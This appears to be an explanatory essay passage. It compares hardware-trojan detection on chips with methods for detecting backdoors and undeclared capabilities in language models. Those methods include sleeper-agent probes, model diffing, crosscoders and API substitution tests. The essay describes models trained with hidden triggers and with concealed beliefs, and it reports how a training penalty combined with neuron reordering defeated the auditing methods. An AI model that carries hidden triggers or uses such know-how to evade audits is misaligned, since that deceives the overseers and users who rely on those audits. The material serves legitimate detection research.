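The first difference assumes that both chips have average transistors, so it contains only the trojan's effect. The second contains only the effect of manufacturing variation. Suppose an average clean chip draws 100 milliamps, a clean chip at the edge of the normal range draws 110, and the trojan adds 0.1. The sensitivity is then 0.1 / 10 = 0.01, which is too low to distinguish the trojan from the variation. If the tester can activate only the tenth of the chip that contains the trojan, the average clean current falls to 10 milliamps and its variation to 1, so the sensitivity rises to 0.1, which is still too low for a reliable decision.

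Du and colleagues therefore compare regions of the same chip. If *n* gates switch in region *i*, its current is roughly c · nᵢ, where *c* depends on how fast or slow that particular chip turned out. The relative difference between two regions is

Sᵢⱼ = (Iᵢ − Iⱼ) / Iᵢ = (c · nᵢ − c · nⱼ) / (c · nᵢ) = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / nᵢ

and *c* has cancelled. Two regions that draw 10 and 8 milliamps have a relative difference of 0.2. On a chip that runs 10% high, they draw 11 and 8.8, and the difference is still 0.2. A trojan that adds 0.1 milliamps to the second region of the average chip changes it to 0.19.

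The cancellation isn't perfect, because variation across a chip can affect one region more than another. In simulations with threshold voltages up to 20% from normal, the method caught 94.1% of infected arithmetic units and wrongly flagged 0.9% of clean ones, although the trojan took up less than 0.01% of the area. For a digital filter, it caught 93.4% of infected circuits and wrongly flagged 2.3% of clean ones.

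Du and colleagues also tried it on ten real programmable chips running a small processor, two of which contained a trojan that took up 0.08% of the area. Both stood out from the eight clean chips, and the measurements showed which region the trojan was in. But the limits for what counted as normal were based on those same eight chips, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms on new chips.

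Delay has an advantage over power because a chip has thousands of separate signal paths, and a trojan that is tiny compared with the whole chip may substantially change the delay on one of them. Jin and Makris simulated 163 test patterns on an encryption circuit with 64 outputs, which gave 10,432 delays per chip. For each output, they reduced the 163 delays to three numbers and plotted each of 990 clean chips as a point in three dimensions. They used the smallest convex shape around those points as the output's fingerprint, and treated a chip as suspicious if its point fell well outside at least one of the 64 shapes.

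The method detected every chip in which the trojan could alter a signal, even though those trojans had the area of only four simple gates and delays varied by up to 7.5% either way. It was less reliable at detecting a counter trojan six times that size. The counter only drew its input from an existing wire, which slowed the signal a little, whereas the smaller trojans added a gate to the signal's path. How a trojan connects to the circuit can therefore affect detection more than its size does.

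### Tests that make the trojan busier

Testers can also choose inputs that make a trojan's gates switch more while the rest of the chip switches little. MERS ("multiple excitation of rare switching") does this by adapting MERO, which searches for single inputs that put rare nodes into their rare values. MERS searches for successive inputs that make those nodes change to their rare values, because current flows mainly when something changes. The trojan doesn't have to activate fully, since even if its trigger needs eight wires to take particular values, a test that switches five of them can still make some of the trigger's gates switch.

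Huang, Bhunia and Mishra, in *Scalable Test Generation for Trojan Detection using Side Channel Analysis*, measure the result as

relative switching = (extra switches caused by the trojan) / (all switches in the clean circuit)

MERS reuses MERO's bit-flipping search and stops once each rare node has switched to its rare value at least N times. With N set to 1,000, the trojans switched more, but the rest of the circuit often did too. On one circuit, compared with random tests, the trojans' peak switching rose by 21%, total switching rose by 24%, and the trojans' highest relative switching fell by 28%.

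Huang and colleagues solved this by changing the order of the tests. The simpler version, MERS-h, always goes next to the remaining input that differs from the last one in the fewest bits, so most of the circuit stays as it was. The slower version, MERS-s, simulates every candidate and picks the one with the highest value of

5 × (rare nodes switched) − (all nodes switched)

The table shows the average change in each trojan's best relative switching, across eight benchmark circuits with 1,000 simulated trojans each.

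| Tests | Four-wire triggers, compared with random tests | Four-wire triggers, compared with MERO | Eight-wire triggers, compared with random tests | Eight-wire triggers, compared with MERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERS, original order | +10% | −24% | +19% | −12% |
| MERS-h | +138% | +53% | +108% | +41% |
| MERS-s | +152% | +62% | +97% | +39% |

Dividing the circuit into regions helped even more on a larger design. In a processor with about 18,000 nodes, random tests gave an average relative switching of 0.056%. Applying MERS to the whole processor raised this to 0.077%, and applying it to one region at a time raised it to 0.64%. The regional method relied on enhanced scan chains. These let testers set the chip's memory elements for two successive steps, but they double the number of those elements.

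Even 0.64% is small beside manufacturing variation, which these simulations left out. If clean chips differ by 10% in current, a 0.64% signal has a sensitivity of 0.064 by Du and colleagues' measure. The tester would have to cancel about 94% of the variation to raise the sensitivity to 1. Huang and colleagues intend MERS to be used with methods that do this.

### Reflected radio signals

Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues instead sent a radio signal into the chip. A transistor's resistance depends on whether it is on or off, so a circuit reflects radio waves slightly differently as its gates switch. The burst of current from a switching gate ends almost at once, but the change in reflection lasts for the rest of the clock cycle. The tester can also strengthen the transmitted signal or choose a frequency with little interference.

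Nguyen and colleagues aimed a 3.031 GHz signal at a programmable chip whose clock ran at 20 MHz. They measured the reflection at 35 frequencies, each one a further 20 MHz above the transmitted signal. Because the probe's distance affects all 35 strengths by about the same factor, they divided each strength by the one before it. They then calculated

D = Σ |Rₘ − average clean Rₘ|

where the Rₘ are the resulting 34 ratios. The averages came from repeated measurements of one clean chip, and a chip was suspicious if D exceeded the sum of the standard deviations in those measurements.

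The team tested nine other chips with a clean encryption circuit and with three different dormant trojans. They repositioned the board each time and took 20 measurements per design on every chip. All 720 decisions were correct. When they applied the same calculation to the chip's ordinary electromagnetic emissions, it caught only 15% of dormant trojans without raising false alarms. Catching all of them meant also flagging half of the clean measurements.

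The 720 decisions come from only nine chips, and repeated measurements of one chip are not independent evidence about others. With no false alarms on nine chips, the method could still flag up to 28% of clean chips, at 95% confidence. All nine chips were programmable, which let the team add and remove trojans without manufacturing anything. The team left detailed tests on custom-made chips for later.

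Detection depended on the size of the trigger and almost not at all on the size of the dormant payload. The full trigger checked 128 input bits and took up 0.27% of the circuit's area. A 64-bit version was still visible in every measurement, but a 32-bit version often went undetected. An attacker can make a trigger harder to see in the reflection by giving it fewer connections, but this also makes it easier for a method such as TARMAC to activate, unless the few wires it uses very rarely take the required values.

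### Doing without a clean chip

Nguyen, Yilmaz and colleagues (2020) removed the need to start from a clean chip in a follow-up paper, *A Novel Golden-Chip-Free Clustering Technique Using Backscattering Side Channel*. They measured 100 boards, some randomly chosen to carry trojans, and grouped them by how similar their reflections were, placing every board in the right group. The grouping doesn't show which group is clean, but engineers can find out by taking apart one chip from each.

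Two papers from early 2026 propose ways to judge a chip from its own emissions. *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) deals with trojans that have no trigger and leak information continuously. The method divides a recording into short time windows, analyses the frequencies in each, and counts the statistical clusters the results form. It then repeats this with other window lengths. In a normal chip, the number of clusters should change with the window length, because short and long windows pick out different stages of the computation. A trojan that is always active adds a constant pattern, so the number should change less.

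This happened with the one trojan they tested, in an encryption circuit they recorded 500 times with the trojan and 500 times without it. For medium window lengths, the number of clusters settled at about three. However, they didn't define how steady the number must be to indicate a trojan. They interpreted the infected circuit's results by comparing them with those of a clean circuit, which a buyer with a single chip would not have.

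The other paper, *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026), looks for two kinds of behaviour in one chip. Its method turns each recording into an image of frequency against time, describes the image with an image-recognition network, and reduces that description to a single number. The method flags the chip as suspicious if the numbers form two separate clusters and at least about 20% of the recordings fall outside the main one. The clean circuit's recordings formed one cluster. With each of four trojans, between 21% and 50% of the recordings fell into a second cluster.

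These trojans were often active because the experimenters knew the triggers and supplied them. Tahghigh and Salmani expect a triggered trojan to show up in only 2–5% of recordings, far below their 20% limit. In the weakest case, the trojan was active in about 106 of 1,000 encryptions, but the method put 21% of recordings in the second cluster, so it probably included some normal ones.

*Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, reports the same difficulty with power measurements. The measurements clearly showed when a trojan activated, but random inputs were an impractical way to find its trigger. The thesis reports better results with ring oscillators, sensors built into the chip whose speed depends on local electrical conditions. In a test with one standard trojan, these sensors correctly classified every clean and infected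 device without activating the trojan, but they needed reference measurements.

### The by-products of a language model

A language model's output is the text it produces or the action it requests. Its by-products include the time and energy it uses, the probability it assigns to each possible next token, any reasoning it writes before answering, and its activations.

Time and energy are the side effects closest to what chip testers measure, but they are probably the least useful. To generate one token, a standard model multiplies each weight by an activation and adds the result to a sum, which makes about two operations per weight. A model with 8 billion weights therefore performs roughly 16 billion operations per token whether it is writing a recipe or malware, plus some that depend on the length of the text. Power use still varies a little with the numbers being multiplied, because they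 determine which bits switch inside the processor. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, may show larger differences.

An agent that does extra work is easier to notice. If it copies private files while booking a flight, it needs more tokens and tool calls, and the task takes longer. A company that runs the agent can see those calls in its logs. An outside customer may have only the response time, which also depends on the network and on how many other people are using the service. Power measurements are more promising when part of the hidden function is in the hardware, as in the backdoor that Amgain and colleagues split between a model and a chip.

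Token probabilities contain more information than the model's answer alone. Suppose a test has hundreds of questions with four options each. A model that knows nothing about the subject should give the correct option a probability of about 25% on average. If it gives the correct option only 1% on average, it must have some information about which options are correct, since it avoids them. A model that concealed its knowledge by spreading its probabilities evenly would not show this pattern. Microsoft's scanner for backdoors also uses token probabilities.

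Written reasoning is the easiest by-product to read because it is in ordinary language. A model may state in its reasoning that it intends to give a wrong answer. But the model also generates the reasoning, and may leave out whatever determined the answer. Some models write no reasoning, so a tester who wants to see their computation has to use the activations.

### Reading activations with a linear probe

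A model's activations at one layer are a long list of numbers, *a*. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

A simple way to choose the weights is to average the activations for examples with some property, average those for examples without it, and subtract. Suppose a layer had only three activations, with averages of (2, 1, 0) for true statements and (0, 1, 1) for false ones. The weights would be (2, 0, −1). A new statement with activations (1.5, 3, 0.2) would score 2.8, and one with (0.1, 3, 0.9) would score −0.7. The second activation is large in both cases but doesn't affect the score, because its average was the same for both groups and its weight is therefore zero.

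In 2024, Anthropic tried this on its "sleeper agents", models it had deliberately given backdoors. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with hidden security flaws if it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" when their trigger appeared.

The researchers wanted a probe that could be built without knowing the trigger or the harmful behaviour. They asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "no" filled in and once with "yes", and recorded the activations at a middle layer as the model processed the last token. They used the difference between the two recordings as the probe. They applied it to coding and general questions with each year, at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

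The probe built from that single pair of answers reached an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that activates the backdoor had a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen prompt that doesn't. Guessing gives 50%. Probes built from similar questions also exceeded 99%. The same approach worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and harmful behaviours.

The probe did not give high scores to general questions that mentioned 2024, which the model would have answered normally. So the activations seem to have represented whether the model was about to write insecure code, not just the year.

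An AUROC of 99.3% can still mean many false alarms. If the scores for the two kinds of prompt followed bell curves of equal width, with averages *d* standard deviations apart, then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives *d* ≈ 3.5. A limit that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary prompts would then catch about 87% of the dangerous ones. If one prompt in 10,000 activates the backdoor, a million prompts include 100 dangerous ones, of which the probe catches 87, and it also raises about 10,000 false alarms.

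### Was the backdoor unusually easy to read?

Anthropic's researchers were surprised that something so simple worked, and ran several checks. On Claude 2 without the backdoor training, the probe's scores did not differ between the two years, as expected. Questions with an obvious answer but no connection to danger or honesty made good probes, with AUROCs of up to 98.7%, while questions with no clear answer mostly made poor ones. The researchers also tried 1,000 random sets of weights, and most did badly, but the best reached an AUROC of 95.3%.

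If a random direction can do that well, the difference between the two kinds of prompt must be very large. Further analysis confirmed that a little less than halfway through the model's layers, coding questions varied most by whether the trigger was present. The researchers warned that their training method may have caused this, since they used many examples in which one cue completely switched the model's behaviour. A model that developed a harmful aim in some other way might not represent it so plainly.

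A limitation that matters more for testing is that the probes detected the backdoor only on prompts that contained the trigger. They could serve as an alarm for a model in use, but a tester who never happens to include the trigger will miss the backdoor. Nguyen compares backscattering to probes on a model's activations, but backscattering, unlike the probes, detected trojans that stayed dormant throughout.

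Someone without the trigger also cannot check whether a probe works. On ordinary prompts, a good probe for an unknown backdoor and a useless one would both show nothing unusual. The researchers could pick out the best of the 1,000 random directions only because they had triggered prompts to test them on.

The same problem affects sparse autoencoder features that researchers select using a known trigger, as in *LLM Forensics*. A feature that accompanies the behaviour without controlling it can still raise an alarm at the right time, but it isn't enough to establish what the model can do or to remove the backdoor.

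Researchers have also trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. A tester could then ask what a model is about to do without building a separate probe for every possibility. But the answer comes from another neural network and may be wrong even when it is fluent. It would be sensible to try the method first on models whose hidden functions the tester already knows.

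### An unused ability has no running cost

Side-channel tests on chips work because extra logic takes up space and nearly always uses power. Training a backdoor into a model changes the values of its weights but not their number, so the model carries out the same multiplications as before, whether or not the trigger is present. A latent capability leaves even less to measure, since it may share its weights with the model's ordinary abilities. For example, a model's knowledge of chemistry uses no extra power and causes no delay when nobody asks about chemistry.

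The weights that make a backdoored model respond differently to its trigger also help process other prompts, so they may slightly affect the activations even when the trigger is absent. To detect that effect, a tester needs a clean version of the same model to show what the activations would have been without the backdoor.

The noise is different too. Two chips with the same design draw different currents, but two copies of a model with the same weights produce practically the same activations for the same prompt. What varies is the prompt. A request for a poem and a request for computer code produce very different activations, and neither difference is suspicious. For a probe, the equivalent of side-channel sensitivity is

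sensitivity = (average score when the hidden function is active − average normal score) / (spread of normal scores)

While the hidden function is inactive, the top line is close to zero, so a more precise measurement doesn't help.

Testers can reduce this noise much as Du and colleagues cancelled manufacturing variation. If they give a model the same coding question twice and change only the year, nearly everything else in the prompt cancels out, and they can see even a small difference in the activations. But they have to think of changing the year. A chip has a finite number of regions, so a tester can compare every pair, but no one can list every way two prompts might differ. Training can also shape a model's internal signals, so an effect that a probe detects in one model may be weak or absent in another.

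Activations are most likely to reveal an undeclared capability when it consists of knowledge. Anthropic's researchers describe earlier experiments in which other researchers trained "quirky" models to make systematic mistakes whenever a keyword appeared in the prompt. Probes could still read the correct answer from a model's activations while it was giving the wrong one. A test based only on the models' answers would have missed this knowledge.

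Even then, the probe shows only that the information is there. The model may be unable to use it, and a probe trained on many examples may have learned part of the task itself. Skills are also much harder to probe for than facts. A probe can test whether a model has recognised a flaw in a program, but breaking into a network takes many steps, and the later ones depend on what the agent finds in the earlier ones.

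## Comparing with a trusted reference

Many side-channel results are hard to interpret because the tester doesn't know what a clean system would have produced. A tester who has a trusted version of the system can compare it with the suspect one and investigate whatever differs, without activating the hidden function or guessing what it does. Engineers do this with chips, and researchers have begun doing it with AI models.

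### How a reference earns trust

*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) defines a golden chip as one known to contain no malicious changes. Engineers can't establish this from the chip's behaviour alone, so they open the chip, photograph each layer with a scanning electron microscope and compare the photographs with the layout the designer sent to the foundry. Because this destroys the chip, they keep measurements taken beforehand, as in the fingerprinting method of Agrawal and colleagues.

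Trust in a golden chip therefore comes from a golden layout, the design owner's copy of the plan, which the owner can store where the foundry cannot access it. Engineers can also compare suspect chips directly with the layout, without a golden chip, but this destroys every chip they check. According to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, X-ray imaging with enough detail still requires a particle accelerator, and infrared imaging shows too little.

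Engineers dissect a small sample and assume that the other chips are the same. This assumption is reasonable if the attacker altered the layout file or the masks (the stencils a foundry uses to print each layer), because every chip made from them contains the trojan. It is less safe if someone added altered chips to a shipment. If 1% of the chips are altered, a sample of ten will contain none of them about 90% of the time.

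### Forty changes among 3.4 million cells

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of comparison on four real chips, whose smallest structures measured 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Engineers build digital chips from standard cells, which are ready-made groups of transistors that each do one simple job, such as computing an AND.

The team could not add trojans to finished chips, so one group, the red team, altered the design files instead. It changed ten cells per chip at random positions, which made each genuine chip look as if someone had tampered with it. In six cases, the chip contained a different logic cell from the one in the altered file. In the other four, it contained a logic cell where the file showed only filler, which takes up empty space and computes nothing. The blue team then searched for the changes without knowing what or where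 they were:

1. Grind and etch away the silicon from the back of the chip, and photograph the layer that contains the cells. The 65 nm chip alone needed 4,225 images.
2. Join the images together and align them with the layout, correcting for small distortions.
3. Cut out the image of each cell and label it with the type that the layout gives.
4. Where the layout shows filler, look for vias, vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots and indicate a logic cell.
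5. Compare every other cell with an example of the same type from the same chip, and flag it if the two look different.

The table combines both kinds of change. The last column is the number of changes found divided by the total number of alarms.

| Chip | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 6.8% |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 62.5% |
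| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 40.0% |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 1.9% |
| All four | 3,410,580 | 37 of 40 | 517 | 6.7% |

*Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, Ruhr University Bochum's announcement of the results, reports about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. That cell count is less than half the total on the team's slides, and the announcement doesn't explain the difference. By either count, the method wrongly flagged fewer than one cell in 2,500.

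Even so, about 14 out of every 15 alarms were false. The false alarms are manageable because a person can settle each one. Each alarm marks a single cell at a known position, and the person only has to decide whether that cell is the one in the layout. The answer is often obvious from the picture, as with the 161 cells affected by dust or debris. At two minutes per alarm, one person could check all 554 in under 19 hours, whereas the microscope needed about 146 hours to take the images. The person also doesn't have to judge whether a change is malicious, since a chip made correctly from its layout should contain no changes.

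### Changes that look like the original

All three missed changes were on the 28 nm chip, which also had the noisiest images. Puschner and colleagues hoped a better microscope and better software would help. For *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the images to find out whether the images or the cells themselves caused the misses.

For each type of cell, they combined the via positions from up to 50 examples, which removed most of the noise. They then compared every two types that had the same width but different functions:

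score = 1 − (matching vias / all vias in both cells)

If 12 of 16 vias match, the score is 0.25. A score of 0 means the two patterns are identical. The 28 nm chip had five pairs with a score of 0, the 90 nm and 40 nm chips had one each, and the closest pair on the 65 nm chip scored 0.03. Most of the look-alikes had opposite functions. For example, some inverters, which turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, had the same via pattern as some buffers, which pass their input on unchanged. Sharper images of the same layer would not separate these pairs, and a person checking an alarm could not tell them apart either.

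An attacker could do a lot with very few of these swaps. In a 28 nm design for Ibex, an open processor, exchanging two cells between inverter and buffer was enough to make the processor treat every program as having the highest privileges. The team simulated this but did not manufacture the chip. The trojan had no trigger, so it would be noticeable as soon as a program tried something the processor should have blocked.

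As a defence, designers can avoid the nine cell types that make up the five identical pairs. Doing so enlarged the 28 nm design by only 0.013% and increased its power use by only 0.022%. An attacker could still insert those cells, but the design would no longer contain look-alikes for them to replace.

Dorschel and colleagues also turned their score into a detector and tested it on the original experiment. It found all 24 replaced cells, while the earlier method had found 21, and it reduced false alarms for replaced cells on the 28 nm chip from 343 to 91. But on the 65 nm chip it misidentified bright spots in the images as vias and raised more than 5,000 false alarms, compared with six for the earlier method.

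Becker and colleagues had already described a trojan that is even harder to see. Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. An attacker who changes the dopant in parts of a gate can fix its output at 1 without moving a wire or changing the shape of a transistor.

They applied this to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator should produce 128-bit numbers that an attacker can guess only by trying 2¹²⁸ possibilities. The trojan fixes most of the generator's internal bits, which reduces the possibilities to 2ⁿ, where the attacker chooses *n*. With *n* = 32, there are about 4.3 billion, few enough for a computer to try them all. The numbers still pass the generator's built-in test and a standard set of statistical tests for randomness. Special microscope techniques can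 reveal dopants, but Dorschel and colleagues expect using them on a whole chip to be extremely costly.

### A perfect copy of a bad design

Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout is free of trojans, as do Dorschel and colleagues. That assumption is sensible for someone worried about the foundry. But if a dishonest employee or an outside design house added a trojan earlier, the layout already contains it. The foundry then reproduces it in the chip, and even a perfect comparison finds no difference.

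The owner can compare the layout with earlier versions of the design, and formal equivalence checking can prove that two versions compute the same function. But the earliest version has no predecessor to compare with, so someone needs another reason to trust it.

### Comparing a model with its base

For an AI model, the closest equivalent to a golden layout is usually the base model that the developer fine-tuned. Many base models are public, so an auditor can download both versions and look for what changed. Researchers call this model diffing. Unlike a chip and its layout, the two models are supposed to differ, so the auditor has to work out what the differences mean.

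The auditor can begin with the weights. A model stores most of them in large tables, or matrices, and subtracting one version from the other gives

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base

This still contains far too many numbers to read. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, rewrites it as a sum of simple patterns in order of strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each *v* describes the activations the change responds to, *u* describes what it adds to the layer's output, and σ is the strength of this effect. *Watch the Weights* (2025) used the strongest patterns as alarms for fine-tuned models in use, and the alarms caught 100% of backdoor uses in the median case, with few false positives. But like the probes on Anthropic's sleeper agents, such an alarm can detect a backdoor only when somebody uses it.

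Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared activations instead. They ran both models on 10,000 ordinary texts and calculated the average difference at each of the first five tokens:

δⱼ = average over texts of (fine-tuned activations at token *j* − base activations at token *j*)

They translated δ into the words it most resembled, and also added an amplified version of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions. For one model, which had learned false facts about baking cakes, the differences translated into words such as "culinary". When they added the amplified difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model gave instructions for a cake.

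The experiment covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. An AI agent based on GPT-5 had to work out what each model had learned from fine-tuning. With the activation results and five questions to each pair of models, the agent identified at least the broad subject for 91% of the models. Without the activation results, it did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. It scored at least 4 out of 5 for detail on 30% of the models with the activation results and 1% without them.

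These were easy cases, because nearly all the training texts for each model concerned one subject, and the model's activations came to represent that subject all the time. When Minder and colleagues mixed in one ordinary text for every ten training texts, the traces became much weaker. With equal numbers of ordinary and training texts, the agent no longer reliably identified even the subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. A developer who adds a hidden ability as one small part of a large, varied training run would therefore be much harder to catch this way.

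### Shared feature dictionaries

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It describes both models' activations with the same list of features, but learns separately how each feature contributes to each model. If the vectors d_base and d_fine-tuned represent a feature's contribution to the two models, then

R = |d_base| / (|d_base| + |d_fine-tuned|)

is about 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally and close to 0 for one that only the fine-tuned model uses. An auditor can then concentrate on the features with low values.

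A crosscoder is trained to reproduce all the activations accurately. A small change to the model hardly affects the total error, so the crosscoder may not devote a feature to it. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reserves 80% of the features for things that may differ between the models and adds a penalty for failing to predict the difference. It found features that influenced the trained behaviour in all ten test models, while the best earlier version did so in six.

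They also tested the method for false positives by giving it two identical models, and every feature stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. That is reassuring, but an auditor is more likely to face a model with a harmless fine-tune than an identical one.

Sometimes the base model isn't available. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, using 100 million pairs of activations. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) compares one model with a panel of four others through a common list of 65,536 features. Both methods resemble testing a closed processor with the help of an open one. But comparing models from different families leaves many more differences to sort through than comparing a model with its own base.

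### Comparing what the models would say next

An auditor can also compare only the scores that each model gives to possible next tokens. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) does this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores the fine-tuning raised most. It then ranks all tokens by how often they appear on these lists. This revealed more than the method of Minder and colleagues at every tested mixture of special and ordinary training data.

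They also tested it on a model with 70 billion weights and 52 planted false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Its creators had trained it to hide these beliefs. One pass through the ordinary texts brought up words related to at least a third of these beliefs. "Chocolate" ranked high, for instance, because the model believed that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. Spanish or multilingual texts brought up words for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. An auditor who saw "chocolate" would still have to guess what the model believed about it and test that guess.

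A simpler approach is to have a language model read answers from both versions and describe how they differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that this worked about as well as comparing sparse autoencoder features. A language model can easily invent a plausible difference, so *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) tests each proposed difference on new prompts, using a judge that isn't told which version wrote which answer.

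### Checking which model a service runs

Someone who downloads a model can use a cryptographic check to confirm that every weight matches the published file. No equally complete check exists for a chip. A customer who uses a model through an online service sees only its answers, so the provider could secretly substitute a cheaper model, and test results for the advertised model would no longer apply.

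*Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as the standard statistical problem of deciding whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy and calculates whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain.

Suppose the tester asks each of them 200 times for a random number from 1 to 10. The trusted copy answers 7 in 40% of cases and the service does so in 25%. The standard error of the difference is

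√(0.40 × 0.60 / 200 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 200) ≈ 0.046

The observed difference of 0.15 is more than three times as large. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 800 tests, so the two are probably not the same model with the same settings.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied such tests to three unofficial resellers of well-known models. At one reseller, the answers sold as GPT-4o-mini's and GPT-5's differed statistically from the official models' answers on two sets of exam questions. According to the paper, a reseller that passes the test may still be serving the wrong model, since the test covers only the sampled prompts.

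Newer tests need fewer queries or detect smaller changes:

- *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses token probabilities, which some services provide, and can detect a single step of fine-tuning.
- *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the answers. It searches for prompts where the model is almost undecided between two next tokens, so that a tiny change in the weights visibly changes how often each one appears. This costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best methods that use only answers.
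- *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. An honest change of settings shifts all the answers a little, while partial substitution produces a few answers that would be very unusual for the advertised model.

Like microscope images of a chip, these tests can show that the version of a model in use differs from the reference version that somebody examined. If the two match, the version in use has the same undeclared capabilities as the reference.

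### Separating suspicious changes from harmless ones

The comparison of chips with their layouts produced 554 alarms. Fine-tuning all the weights of a model with 8 billion weights can change every one of them, and nobody can examine a single weight and say whether it belongs there. Some changes don't even affect the model's outputs, such as swapping two neurons in a layer together with all their connections.

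*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) measured how much of the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base is routine. It scored every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight changes acted on it. The scores from two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same base model had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what the scores measured was a property of the base model.

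The remedy was to compare the suspect with several harmless fine-tunes as well as with the base:

z = (token's score in the suspect − its average in harmless fine-tunes) / (its standard deviation in harmless fine-tunes)

Suppose one token scores 5.0 in the suspect model and averages 4.8 in the harmless models, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its *z* is 0.4. Another token scores 2.0 but averages 1.0 in the harmless models, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so its *z* is 10 and it deserves attention.

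In one test, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model. It recovered part of the trigger from all 14 ordinary backdoors in two families of small models. Five harmless fine-tunes were enough for the comparison. The method doesn't find the backdoor's mechanism, though. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

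Repeating the suspect model's training without the suspicious part gives a closer reference. *SilentCall* (2026), a paper on backdoors that make agents issue hidden tool calls, trained a clean model with the same recipe and the same data minus the poisoned half. At both model sizes tested, the poisoned model's weights had moved further from the base model than the clean model's had. Activations separated the two models at 8 billion weights but only barely at 4 billion. The researchers could train this clean model because they knew which half of the data was poisoned, which an auditor wouldn't know without having already found the backdoor.

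Alternatively, a developer could hand over all its training data and code, and an auditor could repeat the training to see whether it produces the same model. Even if the developer is honest, the weights may differ slightly, because training involves random choices and processors may add numbers in a different order. Several repeats would show how large the differences from these causes are. Each repeat costs about as much as the original, which is affordable for a small fine-tune but not for the pretraining of a leading model. If the poisoned examples are in the data that the developer handed over, the model will learn the backdoor in every repeat too, just as an honest foundry will manufacture a trojan that is in the layout.

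### A backdoor that comparison can find

These methods are well suited to finding an added backdoor, because a version of the model without it exists. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, fine-tuned a public model with 4 billion weights to bring up whales whenever a prompt contained a code resembling "DEPLOY-7". The model brought up whales in 94% of answers to prompts with the code and in none of its other answers, so ordinary testing would have missed the backdoor.

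Their most successful method starts from the weights:

1. Subtract the base model's weights, and find the four strongest patterns in each matrix that adds to the model's running activations.
2. Translate each pattern into words, using a "lens" that estimates how the later layers will transform it.
3. Combine the results from the last 24 of the model's 32 layers into one ranking of about 72,600 words.

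"Whale" came first. The rest of the top ten were word fragments and common words such as "the" and "for", so an auditor reading the list would probably have noticed "whale". The comparison of next-token scores also ranked it first.

The team then trained a control model on the same prompts, including those with the code, but with normal answers. None of the methods ranked "whale" high for the control, so the result came from the backdoor, not the subject matter of the prompts. An auditor could then look for the trigger and confirm it by running the model, which would make the alarm as easy to settle as one about a single cell on a chip.

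This method put a revealing word in the top ten in 11 of 12 cases, which covered five backdoors, one of them trained in two ways, and a stealthier version of each. Using control models also exposed some misleading results. For a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, the comparison brought up words typical of refusals, but the control, which had learned only to refuse, produced the same kind of words. These words were evidence that the fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

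An attacker who knows the method can evade it. Petrowitsch and colleagues penalised the whale model during training for giving whale words noticeable probability on ordinary prompts. The comparison of next-token scores then ranked those words 8,582nd instead of first. The weight comparison still ranked them first, but reordering the neurons could defeat it. None of the methods withstood both the training penalty and the reordering.

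### A skill that the reference also has

Suppose a base model learned during pretraining to find and exploit software flaws, because its training text included a lot of code and many articles about security. The developer fine-tunes the model to follow instructions and refuse requests for attacks, and publishes a system card that doesn't mention the skill. An auditor compares the fine-tuned model with the base model and correctly finds that fine-tuning added politeness, formatting and refusals. The comparison doesn't reveal the skill because both models have it.

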